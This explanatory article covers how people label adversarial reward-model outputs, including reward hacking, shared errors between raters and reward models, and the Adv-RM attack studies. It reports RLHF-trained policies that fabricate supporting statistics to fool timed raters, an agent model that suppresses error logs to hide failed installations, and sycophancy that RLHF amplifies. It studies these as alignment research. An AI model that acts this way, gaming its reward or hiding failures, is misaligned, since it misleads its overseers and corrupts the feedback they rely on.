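# Human labeling of adversarial reward-model outputs that are hard to judge

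## What adversarial outputs are and why someone has to label them

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how highly a person would rate the response. Companies that train large language models use it in place of human raters, who are too slow and expensive to grade every response in a training run. But reward models give some bad responses high scores, and a language model trained to get high scores tends to learn to produce those responses.

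An adversarial output is a bad, or probably bad, response that someone selects or generates because the reward model scores it highly. Developers search for these outputs, label them as bad and retrain the reward model on them. This works only if someone recognizes that the outputs are bad. Because the reward model is trained to predict human judgments, a response that it wrongly scores highly may mislead a human too.

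### From preference pairs to a score

The wider technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. Next they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Then they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

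The second step uses preference pairs. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which becomes the "chosen" response, while the other becomes the "rejected" one. Developers collect data in this form largely because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, in which case the chosen one is just the less bad of the two.

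To get from pairs to scores, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the whole thing to minimize a loss that comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x, y_c) - R_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $R_\theta$ is the score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a rater would prefer $y_c$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores hard toward the opposite order. The formula has no term for truth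 or quality, so when the rater marks the wrong response, training pushes the scores just as hard in the wrong direction.

The third step adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the second term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty slows the policy's drift into strange text. It does not remove the underlying trouble, which is that the score comes from a learned model.

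Early in training, score and quality usually rise together. Later, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimization pushes the policy toward kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. The score then rises while the quality developers wanted falls, which is called reward hacking. It differs from overfitting because the policy does get better at its assigned goal, but the goal itself is slightly wrong.

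Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it gives everything the same value. This standard is very strict, and actual training reaches only some policies, so the theorem does not imply that any particular run will go wrong. But it does imply that patching a useful reward model will always leave some policy that could hack it.

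Some reward hacking is easy to spot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 because a reward signal for one of ChatGPT's personalities accidentally favored creature metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that employees noticed the goblins as soon as testing of a later model began.

### Three rewards

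Other failures are harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward" that help explain why.

The oracle reward reflects what developers want, such as a correct answer or a working program. Determining it can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale, but researchers can afford it for a few hundred test items and use the result as the gold label. The human reward is what an individual rater approves in the time available. The proxy reward is the reward model's score. Because developers fit the proxy to human ratings, it inherits the raters' weaknesses. If a confident tone sways raters, it probably also raises the reward model's score, and a policy that exploits this will mislead people as well. A shared error is a flaw of this kind, which skews the reward model's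 score and the rater's judgment in the same direction.

How much the human reward differs from the oracle depends partly on how much time raters have. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a program. Commercial raters also have time limits. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a Guardian report, describes a rater of Google's Gemini models whose limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), more than half of the data workers with an estimated time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work. The survey also found that 87 percent of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate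 training.

A Google spokesperson said, in a statement that appears in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that such ratings help measure how well systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". So these accounts are decent evidence that raters hurry, but we can't infer much from them about what any given reward model learned from hurried ratings.

Developers can train a policy without raters on some tasks by checking its outputs against unit tests or reference answers, and they increasingly do this for mathematics and code. They still use reward models for qualities that no program can check. Even when a program can check the answer, a correct answer is only part of what developers want. Wang and colleagues note that a policy that guesses the right answer and invents the reasoning gets the same reward as one that worked it out.

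### The hardening loop

The idea of actively searching for a reward function's mistakes goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper described a learning system as the adversary of its own reward function, which is usually static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. It suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for scenarios that the learning system rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. The paper compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and a second learns to detect them, and added that the checking agent would need to be more powerful than the learning system, in a "somewhat subtle sense".

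Two years later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that developers could in principle solve this sort of gaming by improving the reward model, but that whether they could do so in practice was arguably among the biggest open questions about the approach. They also noted that an agent acting in an environment cannot feed its reward model arbitrary inputs and must actually bring about the deceptive situation. This constraint mostly disappears with language models, since the policy generates the text that the reward model scores.

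Applied to language models, the 2016 idea becomes a loop.

1. Search. Developers generate many responses and keep the suspects: those that the reward model scores highly but that there is some reason to distrust, for example because a second reward model scores them low.
2. Adjudicate. A person or a panel decides whether each suspect is really bad.
3. Add. Each confirmed bad response goes into a new preference pair as the rejected response, with a decent response to the same prompt as the chosen one.
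4. Retrain. Developers train the reward model on the old pairs and the new ones together.
5. Repeat. They run the search against the new reward model, and stop when it finds little or nothing.

Adversarial training can reduce reward hacking. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that adversarially trained reward models suffered less reward hacking and produced better-aligned policies. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a method called Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to produce suspected adversarial outputs. With it, they could run RLHF for about three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

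These systems mostly leave out the second step. Bukharin and colleagues observe that the 2016 paper never implemented its proposal, and they judge that relying on human annotators as it proposed would be expensive and difficult. Their method adds suspect outputs to the training data without human annotation. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also label automatically because of cost, though they say further rounds of human annotation could be added to their method.

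For Pathmanathan and Huang, a usable example must belong unambiguously to the good or the bad class, and the reward model's score must contradict that class. They meet the first condition by generating the bad responses with a policy trained on reversed preferences, so each label follows from how the response was produced. Labeling by construction is a sensible way to get cheap training data, but a response whose badness is hard to establish fails the first condition, and adjudication would matter most for such responses.

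A similar gap appears in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), whose proposed search treats the human label as the truth even though its section on scalable oversight explains why the label often isn't. In the paper's example of an office-cleaning robot, developers want to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail, but training has to rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. An adjudicator who spends hours on a review comes close to the oracle reward, while one who takes a quick look mostly reproduces the human reward, whose weaknesses the reward model has already learned.

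### What a rater can and cannot catch

Any bad output falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the reward model gives it a high score and whether the rater approves it.

| | Rater not fooled | Rater fooled |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model not fooled** | The policy gains nothing by producing the output, and the search does not return it. | The rater is wrong, but the policy still gains nothing, and the search does not return the output. |
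| **Reward model fooled** | The output becomes a rejected response, and retraining can lower its score. | Shared error: the output keeps its high score, or even enters the training data as a good response. |

The search returns only outputs with high scores, so for bad outputs the adjudicator works entirely in the bottom row.

Bukharin and colleagues provide an example from the bottom left. They attacked Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which was then among the best performers on a public benchmark for reward models, and found that it gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt. A rater with no expertise could reject such a response in a few seconds.

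An example of the bottom right comes from Wen and colleagues, who gave raters a text on open-access publishing and asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. After RLHF, the policy chose the wrong option, that publishers would gain funds. It supported this with fabricated statistics that looked like quotations from the text, including an estimate that open access would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. Catching the fabrication would have required checking the quotations against the source, but raters had only three minutes, and the passages in this test average about 5,000 tokens, which takes more than ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

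That answer came from ordinary RLHF, where nobody was looking for adversarial outputs. It shows that the bottom-right cell has at least one example, but not how many of the suspected adversarial outputs from a deliberate search would belong there.

### Counting a rater's errors

The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the rater approves, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs that the rater rejects. Suppose a search returns ten suspect outputs, and unhurried experts later establish that six are bad and four are good. If the rater approves two of the bad ones and rejects one of the good ones, the false positive rate is 2/6, or 33 percent, the false negative rate is 1/4, or 25 percent, and the overall error rate is 3/10, or 30 percent. This false positive rate is near the low end of the range that Wen and colleagues found, in which timed raters approved between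 30 and 70 percent of wrong outputs, depending on the task and the model.

In the example, five responses enter the training data as rejected. Four of them are bad, but the fifth is good, and retraining will teach the reward model to score responses like it lower. Two other bad responses were missed, so the policy can keep getting reward for them.

The overall error rate can hide this. A rater who rejects every suspect without reading has a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100 percent. That rater is wrong about four of the ten suspects above. If a better search had found nine bad outputs among the ten, the same rater would be wrong only once and would look more accurate than most people who read carefully.

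Pathmanathan and Huang use the same terms for the reward model's own mistakes. They call a bad response with a high score a false positive, so any suspect response that is actually bad is already a false positive when it reaches the rater. If the rater approves it, the response is also a false positive for the rater.

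## Theory: why selecting for high scores makes human labels less reliable

A rater who catches most of the bad answers in an ordinary sample may miss most of the bad answers found by an adversarial search. A small statistical model shows how this can happen even if the rater doesn't change. Nobody has fitted the model to real ratings, so its numbers are only illustrative.

### Splitting a score into its parts

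Suppose that the reward model's score for a response, $S$, and a person's rating of it, $H$, are both simple sums:

$$S = Q + C + M \qquad\qquad H = Q + C + N$$

Here $Q$ is the true quality of the response and $C$ is the shared error, which shifts the score and the rating equally. $M$ is the reward model's own error, and $N$ is the rater's noise, such as a lapse of attention. We assume all four are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

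If a response has a score of 3, each of the three parts of the score contributes 1 on average, because the parts are statistically alike. The rater's noise averages 0, so the expected human rating is 2. The score overstates the quality by two points on average. Relabeling removes the point from the reward model's own error but keeps the point from the shared error.

If the variances differ, each part contributes in proportion to its variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for the case of quality plus independent noise. With all means at zero, it reduces to

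$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

The effect on raters is clearest for bad outputs. Suppose a rater approves any response that looks better than average ($H > 0$). In an ordinary sample, the rater approves 24 percent of responses with a quality of −1, because approval requires $C + N$ to exceed 1. Among those that score 3, $C + M$ must equal 4, so the shared error $C$ averages 2. These responses look like +1 to the rater on average, and the rater approves 79 percent of them.

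Selecting on the score alone raised the false positive rate from 24 to 79 percent. Without shared error, the rate would be 16 percent in both cases, because the score would not help predict what fools the rater.

One plausible source of shared error is that raters like responses that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when the reward model learns this preference. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they average the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. If this average is positive, the learned reward favors agreement, and a little optimization makes the policy agree more often. Because log-odds are unbounded, a few comparisons in which raters almost always prefer the correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. The proof assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model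 that can match the raters' preferences exactly.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers sampled many responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. No raters judged these responses, so the experiment shows the error in reward models but doesn't test whether people make it too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may hold the false belief. If they are right, adjudicators should not judge answers to their own prompts.

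*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that real quality eventually fell as the score kept rising. The simple model is too optimistic here, since its expected quality rises by a third of a point for each additional point of score. Its independent normal noise cannot produce the reported decline.

Changing either of two assumptions can produce the fall. One is that errors are normally distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normal errors weaken the link between a measure and its goal only slowly, but power-law errors, which are extreme much more often, can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated.

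The other assumption is that quality and error are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that, when the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, a higher score still implies higher expected quality, even if they are correlated. But in the example above, the total error $C + M$ has twice the variance of $Q$, so this guarantee does not apply. Suppose that worse responses tend to have larger errors, perhaps because persuasive padding replaces real work. With a covariance of −1.2 between quality and total error, a score of 3 would imply an expected quality of −1.

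### What disagreement between reward models finds

Now take a search that looks for disagreement between two reward models. If they have separate errors $M_1$ and $M_2$ but the same shared error, then

$$S_1 - S_2 = (Q + C + M_1) - (Q + C + M_2) = M_1 - M_2$$

The shared error cancels, so the disagreement reflects only the errors the models don't share. The table shows the expected parts of a first score of 3, under the same assumptions as before.

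| What the search knows | Quality | Shared error | First model's own error | Expected human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model scores 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| First scores 3, second scores 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Both score 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

When the models disagree, most of the high score is an error that the rater doesn't share, so the rating is much lower than the score. The rating stays close to the score when the models agree, even though half of that rating is shared error. A disagreement search therefore mostly sends raters cases they can judge, which improves the labels it produces. But raters' accuracy on those cases is weak evidence of how well they judge responses that both models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM, which relies on several reward models, may miss responses that all of them wrongly score highly.

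Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the scores can separate true quality from shared error, however many reward models there are. If the true quality of some responses rose and the shared error of each fell by the same amount, every score would stay the same. The result does not depend on a normal distribution. Adding a rater who has the same shared error does not make the separation possible, any more than adding another reward model does.

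To measure the shared error, developers therefore need evidence from outside the reward models, such as a unit test or the judgment of an expert with unlimited time. If that evidence is noisy, its noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the reward models' errors. Such measures may be hard to find where they are most needed. When Afrin and Shihab used two AI judges from different model families as outside measures, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

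Averaging several reward models reduces their separate errors, but not the errors they share. In the simple model, the variance of the average error is $1 + 1/J$ for $J$ reward models, so it falls from 2 with one reward model to 1.25 with four, and never goes below 1. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that averaging reduced reward hacking in practice but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against a group of AI evaluators first improved at grade-school math and then got worse, while the group's reward kept rising.

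AI judges can share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

These studies measured errors that AI systems share, and people may not share all of them. Human labeling is especially useful for errors that every reward model makes but a person would notice, and a search for outputs on which reward models disagree will miss these errors.

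### What a label is worth

Even a fairly good search leaves raters with a difficult mix. Suppose it returns 1,000 suspect outputs, of which 400 are bad, and raters approve 65 percent of the bad ones and 80 percent of the good ones. The 65 percent is about the rate Wen and colleagues measured in one of their tests after RLHF, and the 80 percent is an assumption.

| | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
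|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 260 | 140 | 400 |
| Good outputs | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Raters miss 260 bad outputs. They also reject 260 outputs, of which only 140 are bad. If developers add every rejected output to the training data as a bad example, 46 percent of these new labels will be wrong.

A suspect has a 40 percent chance of being bad before anyone reads it. A rejection raises this to 54 percent, and an approval lowers it to 35 percent, which is little information for the effort of a human reading. The raters judge about 620 of the 1,000 suspects correctly, compared with about 600 for someone who approved everything without reading.

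A better search changes how reliable the labels are because it changes the share of suspects that are bad. If 800 of the 1,000 suspects were bad, 88 percent of the rejections would be right, but 76 percent of the approved outputs would be bad. If only 100 were bad, 16 percent of the rejections would be right. In each case, a rejection multiplies the odds that an output is bad by 1.75, the ratio of the rejection rate for bad outputs (35 percent) to the rate for good ones (20 percent).

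All of this assumes that the raters' error rates stay fixed as the search improves. Under the selection model, that assumption may not hold, because a search that reaches higher scores can also find outputs with more shared error.

### When voting backfires

An obvious remedy is to ask several raters and take the majority answer. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a group must choose between two answers and that each member is independently right with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger (odd-sized) group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

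The same arithmetic works in reverse when $p$ is below one half. A rater who approves 65 percent of bad outputs is right about a bad output 35 percent of the time. For five independent raters, the probability that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.35^k\, 0.65^{5-k} \approx 0.181 + 0.049 + 0.005 = 0.235$$

So the panel catches 23.5 percent of the bad outputs, fewer than a single rater does. A panel of 25 would catch about 6 percent.

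If each rater is right about good outputs 80 percent of the time, a majority of the same panel of five is right about them 94 percent of the time. Applied to the 1,000 suspects above, the panel rejects about 129 outputs, of which 94 are bad. Its rejections are right 73 percent of the time, up from 54 percent with a single rater, and overall accuracy rises from 62 to 66 percent. But the panel approves 306 bad outputs, up from 260. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this increase and conclude that voting had helped.

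These figures apply when every bad output is equally deceptive. If instead 60 percent of raters catch each output in an easy half, and only 10 percent catch each output in a hard half, the average rater still catches 35 percent of bad outputs, but a majority of five now catches about 34.6 percent. Voting barely changes the overall rate because it catches more of the easy outputs but almost none of the hard ones.

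The independence premise is also hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't make votes statistically independent, because voters share evidence and habits of thought. One can restore independence by looking only at cases where these common causes are the same, such as those with a particular misleading witness. But in some of those cases most voters will be wrong, so the premise that $p$ exceeds one half fails. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises.

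It avoids this problem by making the weaker assumption that, across cases, voters' competence exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. This is plausible for ordinary questions, but an adversarial search could easily violate it, because selecting cases by their score overrepresents those with a large shared error.

The selection model leads to the same conclusion. A single rater approved 79 percent of the responses with a quality of −1 and a score of 3. A very large panel would approve 92 percent, because averaging its ratings would cancel the individual noise but leave the shared error. In this example, individual noise caused many of the correct rejections.

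### Finding a truth that the majority misses

Some voting rules can overturn a mistaken majority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person to vote and to predict how others will vote. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say no mostly know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect to be in the minority. The actual share of yes votes is therefore lower than the very high predicted share, so the rule picks "no".

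The proof compares two possible worlds. Say that 60 percent of people would vote yes if the true answer were no, and 90 percent would if it were yes. People know these two percentages but not which world they live in, so each predicts a share of yes votes between the two. If the true answer is no, only 60 percent vote yes, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

The rule would work on the suspects above if raters knew that 60 percent of them are good, and that good outputs get 80 percent approval and bad ones 65 percent. A rater who reasoned correctly from these rates and their own impression would predict about 75 percent approval after approving an output, and about 72 percent after rejecting it. For a bad output, the average prediction would be about 74 percent and the actual approval 65 percent, so the rule would reject it even though most raters approved.

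For questions with two answers, Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule always finds the correct one under the following conditions:

- There are infinitely many respondents, whose private evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed.
- Each respondent reasons correctly and knows how the evidence would be distributed in either world.
- Each votes for an answer when its probability passes a common threshold.
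- At least some respondents vote for the wrong answer.

They also proved that no method can guarantee the correct answer from votes and stated confidence alone, so the predictions are essential. The rule still works if respondents predict the vote only for the world they think more likely. Uninformative guesses of 50 percent only move its result toward the majority answer.

In tests with 490 questions on topics including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals and 14 percent for general knowledge. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends the approach to ranking many options when each voter ranks only some of them.

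These conditions would be hard to meet in adjudication. With five raters, chance moves the approval rate by about 21 percentage points, far more than the 9-point gap between prediction and vote in the example. Reducing that variation to half the gap would take roughly 120 raters per output. Raters would also need a realistic idea of how often bad outputs fool people, which they may never have had the opportunity to learn.

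A more basic limit is that asking for predictions cannot recover information that nobody in the group has. If a response contains a fabricated quotation and no rater checks the source, the votes will be the same as for a genuine quotation. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit and note that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer it best supports may be wrong.

### When raters see only part of what happened

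Sometimes raters never see the evidence they need to judge an output. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands while the rater reads only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches a policy in such cases.

In their model, a sequence of events $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. From it the rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief:

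$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

If each event always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited data provably favors the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, so the policy learns to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

In the paper's example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second package, CUDA. The total value is 1 if the agent stops, 11 if the second installation succeeds, and −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth $-4 - r$, where $r$ is how much the rater dislikes concealment. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping.

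Suppose $r = 5$ and a rater who sees that log thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hidden failure. The expected value is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-9) = -2$. An honest failure gets −4, so hiding the failure scores higher, although the true value of a hidden failure is −9. In general, hiding a failure scores higher whenever the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 50 percent here.

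Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and it leads the rater to overestimate its results by more.

More suspicious raters would remove this incentive, but they can create another. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 20 percent of the time, so its expected value is −1 and the agent should stop and take the 1. If the rater thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a quiet log hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth −5. RLHF then favors attempting the installation with full logging, which is worse but easy to verify. They call giving up true reward to look better in this way overjustification. They proved that if the truly optimal policy isn't among those RLHF favors, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

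A rater who has three minutes with a 5,000-token passage arguably also observes it only partially. Lang and colleagues cite the experiments of Wen and colleagues as evidence of deceptive inflation. Adding raters who see the same log and hold the same beliefs would not help.

Knowing exactly what raters believe solves only part of the problem. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can reveal how raters would value the two cases separately. In three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found the optimal one.

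The theory assumes that raters choose between outcomes by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to expected values, but real people do this only roughly. It also describes the policy that is best under the learned reward, and training may stop well short of that policy. The predicted problem arises mostly because the theory assumes raters don't know which policy they are judging. If a rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its likely actions, the average value of what the rater sees would equal the true average value, and hiding errors would gain nothing. Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

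## Attacks on reward models and how their outputs were labeled

Few researchers who attack reward models ask people to judge the outputs one at a time. Usually a rule or another model supplies the label, or the label follows from how the output was made. Adv-RM's developers did show some outputs to human raters, but the results are harder to interpret than they look.

### How Adv-RM finds its outputs and labels them

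The policy that Bukharin and colleagues train as an attacker earns reward for responses that the reward model under attack, the target, scores highly and a second reward model scores low. Simply maximizing the disagreement between the two would not be enough, because both might score a response highly and differ only on how highly. The attacker's reward therefore puts a heavy weight on the second score:

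$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x)$$

Here $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives an ordinary policy's responses to the same prompt. A response that scores below the threshold receives a penalty instead. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so the attacker gains at least as much from lowering the second score by one point as from raising the target's score by eight. In effect, the attacker pushes the second score as low as it can while keeping the target's score above average.

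The weighting and the threshold in the formula both matter. In an experiment where 93 percent of attacks succeeded, giving the two scores equal weight cut the success rate to 16 percent, and dropping the threshold cut it to zero.

A filter then keeps the responses that pass the threshold and whose weighted gap between the scores is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the gap followed a normal distribution, about one ordinary response in 40 would be that extreme. Each remaining response is automatically labeled "rejected" and paired with an ordinary response to the same prompt, one that the target scored above average.

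Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attack outputs resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

The automatic label assumes that strong disagreement means low quality. The researchers tested this by training two smaller reward models on labels from a large one, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which they treated as the gold standard. Among ordinary responses, disagreement between the smaller models was almost unrelated to the gold score (correlation −0.05). Among attack outputs, the correlation was −0.70, so the assumption held fairly well where the method relies on it.

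But the same paper reports a successful attack on that gold standard, which gives high scores to some long texts with gibberish in the middle. The smaller models learned from its labels and may have picked up some of its errors. The test could not detect an error that all three shared.

Attacks also transferred poorly between reward models, weakly in one case and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This fits the selection model, in which a search for disagreement mostly finds errors specific to the target. When the attack stops working after two rounds, the new reward model probably has few of these errors left, but it may have as many shared errors as before.

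### What four raters found

For the human check, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large public reward models and gave the resulting pairs to four annotators, with 50 samples for each attack method. The annotators did not know which method had produced a response. They could choose the better response or rate the two as similar in quality. An attack counted as successful if the target reward model scored the attack output higher and the judge considered it the worse response.

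Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged the same kind of pairs. The table gives success rates, in percent, for Adv-RM and for a policy trained against the reward model for too long.

| Target | Source of outputs | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Over-optimized policy | 20 | 32 | 14 |
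| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Over-optimized policy | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Over-optimized policy | 18 | 23 | 19 |

The standard errors of the human figures are mostly between 5 and 6 percentage points.

Raters did well on the Adv-RM outputs, but the published examples have obvious flaws: a repeated prompt, a patch of gibberish, and text with no punctuation. Success on these is weak evidence that the same raters could judge subtle errors.

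If the raters were right, about a fifth of the attack outputs for Nemotron-4 340B were no worse than the alternative, so automatically labeling them "rejected" would have been wrong. We can't infer the error rate in Adv-RM's own training data from this, because the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues hardened were smaller and trained on different preferences.

The over-optimized policy's outputs are closer to what an adjudicator would face after a real training run. Bukharin and colleagues trained the policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. Raters judged its outputs worse than ordinary ones in only about 18 to 24 percent of cases.

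The outputs may have been mostly fine. Bukharin and colleagues think so, at least in their synthetic experiments, where they found that over-optimized policies often write good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The scores from the gold reward model in those experiments support this view, with only about 8 percent of the over-optimized outputs scoring below the ordinary ones.

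Many of the outputs may instead have been worse, and the raters may have missed this because of shared errors. The gold reward model's agreement does not rule this out, since it was also trained on human preferences.

A little algebra shows why the experiment can't decide between these readings. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that really are worse, $c$ the share of those that raters catch, and $f$ the share of the other outputs that raters wrongly judge worse. Then

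$$\text{share judged worse} = b\,c + (1 - b)\,f$$

Suppose raters never label a good output as bad, so $f = 0$, and they label 20 percent of all outputs as bad. This result is equally consistent with a policy that produces 20 percent bad outputs and raters who catch them all, or a policy that produces 57 percent bad outputs and raters who catch 35 percent of them, the rate in the earlier example of 1,000 suspects. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the 20 percent estimate more precise but leave $b$ and $c$ just as uncertain.

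The "similar quality" option adds to the problem because it is the correct answer when two responses are equally good, but also the natural answer for a labeler who has missed the flaw in one of them.

The raters' verdict was itself the gold label in this design, so the researchers could not separate the two readings. They would have needed an independent gold label, such as prompts with known answers or a slow expert review of the same 50 pairs. The first reading seems plausible for a short training run on general prompts, where there may be little to get badly wrong. But the timed raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved many wrong outputs, so the low figure does not prove that over-optimization did no harm.

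### When a model supplies the gold label

The table's row for Llama-Nemotron 70B is an outlier. Human raters judged 83 percent of the Adv-RM attacks successful, compared with only 24 percent when Llama 405B was the judge. Bukharin and colleagues warn that language models may underestimate the success rate because the attack outputs can fool them too.

Part of the gap may come from the procedure. Each language model compared every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it chose the same response both times. A model that chose inconsistently therefore looks the same in the results as one that preferred the attack output.

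The judge, Llama 405B, and the target are also both Llama models. On the two non-Llama targets, the judge was about as good as the human raters at recognizing bad outputs. This is only one case, but it is the pattern we would expect if related models share errors. A developer who relied on Llama 405B to label the Llama target's outputs would have missed most of the bad ones that people could recognize.

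Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, show the same problem on a larger scale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, as the gold-standard judge to score responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They then trained new policies with these smaller judges in place of the reward model, and used the gold-standard judge to grade the results.

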